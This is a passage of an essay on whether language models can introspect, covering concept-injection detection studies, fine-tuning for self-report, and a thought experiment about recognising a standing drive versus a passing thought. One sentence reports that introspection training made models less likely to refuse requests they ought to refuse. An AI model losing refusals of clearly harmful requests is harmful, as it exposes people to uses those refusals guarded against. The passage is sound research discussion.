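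For the claim about drives, the advantage matters more than what it is called. Any system with introspective access presumably has it because of how it is built, and Song and colleagues ask for a more reliable way to learn about one's own states that takes no more computation. It is harder to say what the models learned to describe. Features are usually small components, and a model could describe thousands of them correctly without recognizing what they form together.

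Training also greatly improves the detection of injected thoughts. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites Rivera and Africa (2026), who fine-tuned models for the task. At best, the models detected 95.5% of injected concepts they had not trained on and correctly named 71.2%, with no false alarms. The training also made the models less likely to refuse requests they should refuse. Singh and colleagues caution that such training may install a mechanism for one task instead of revealing a general ability to introspect.

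That caution matters less to an engineer who only wants accurate reports. A bigger obstacle is that this kind of training requires correct answers. Rivera and Africa knew which concept they had injected, but developers do not have a complete list of a model's drives. They would have to train the model on the drives they had already measured and hope that it learned to report the others. The success with unfamiliar concepts makes this hope reasonable, though a newly injected concept is much easier to report than a drive. Goel and colleagues (2026), cited in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, come closer to the real problem by training models to describe what they learned in fine-tuning.

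### From a passing thought to a standing drive

An injected thought exists only while its effects last in the activations. A drive is stored in the weights and may influence the activations only in certain situations, so a model that inspected its current state might find no trace of it most of the time. Even when the drive was active, finding the relevant concept would not be enough. If the courier robot noticed "shaking" in its thoughts as it approached a bridge, it would not yet know that it avoids shaking, because the same concept might be active in a robot that enjoyed being shaken or was merely describing the road. To recognise a drive, the robot has to know how the concept affects its choices, which the injection experiments don't test because they measure only whether a model can detect a thought and identify what it is about.

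The circuit in Gemma responds when something disturbs the model's normal processing, but a drive present since training is part of that processing. If an engineer doubled the robot's aversion to shaking overnight, a mechanism like Gemma's might detect the change. It would probably never detect the original aversion, because the robot has never been without it. Models might therefore become good at detecting interference with their drives while remaining unaware of the drives themselves.

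Researchers could test this more directly by giving a model a new preference through fine-tuning, letting it make a choice, and asking what influenced that choice. They could then weaken or reverse the preference inside the model, without further training, and see whether its answer changed to match. Atkinson's experiments with Gregor Samsa's washing machines come closest. In them, accurate reports and choices partly depended on the same stored preference, but the reports described what Gregor generally wanted, not what had influenced the model's choice in a particular case. If a model's answers changed with the preference, and an outsider who had read the same conversation could not have predicted them, it would be hard to deny that the model had introspective access to that drive.
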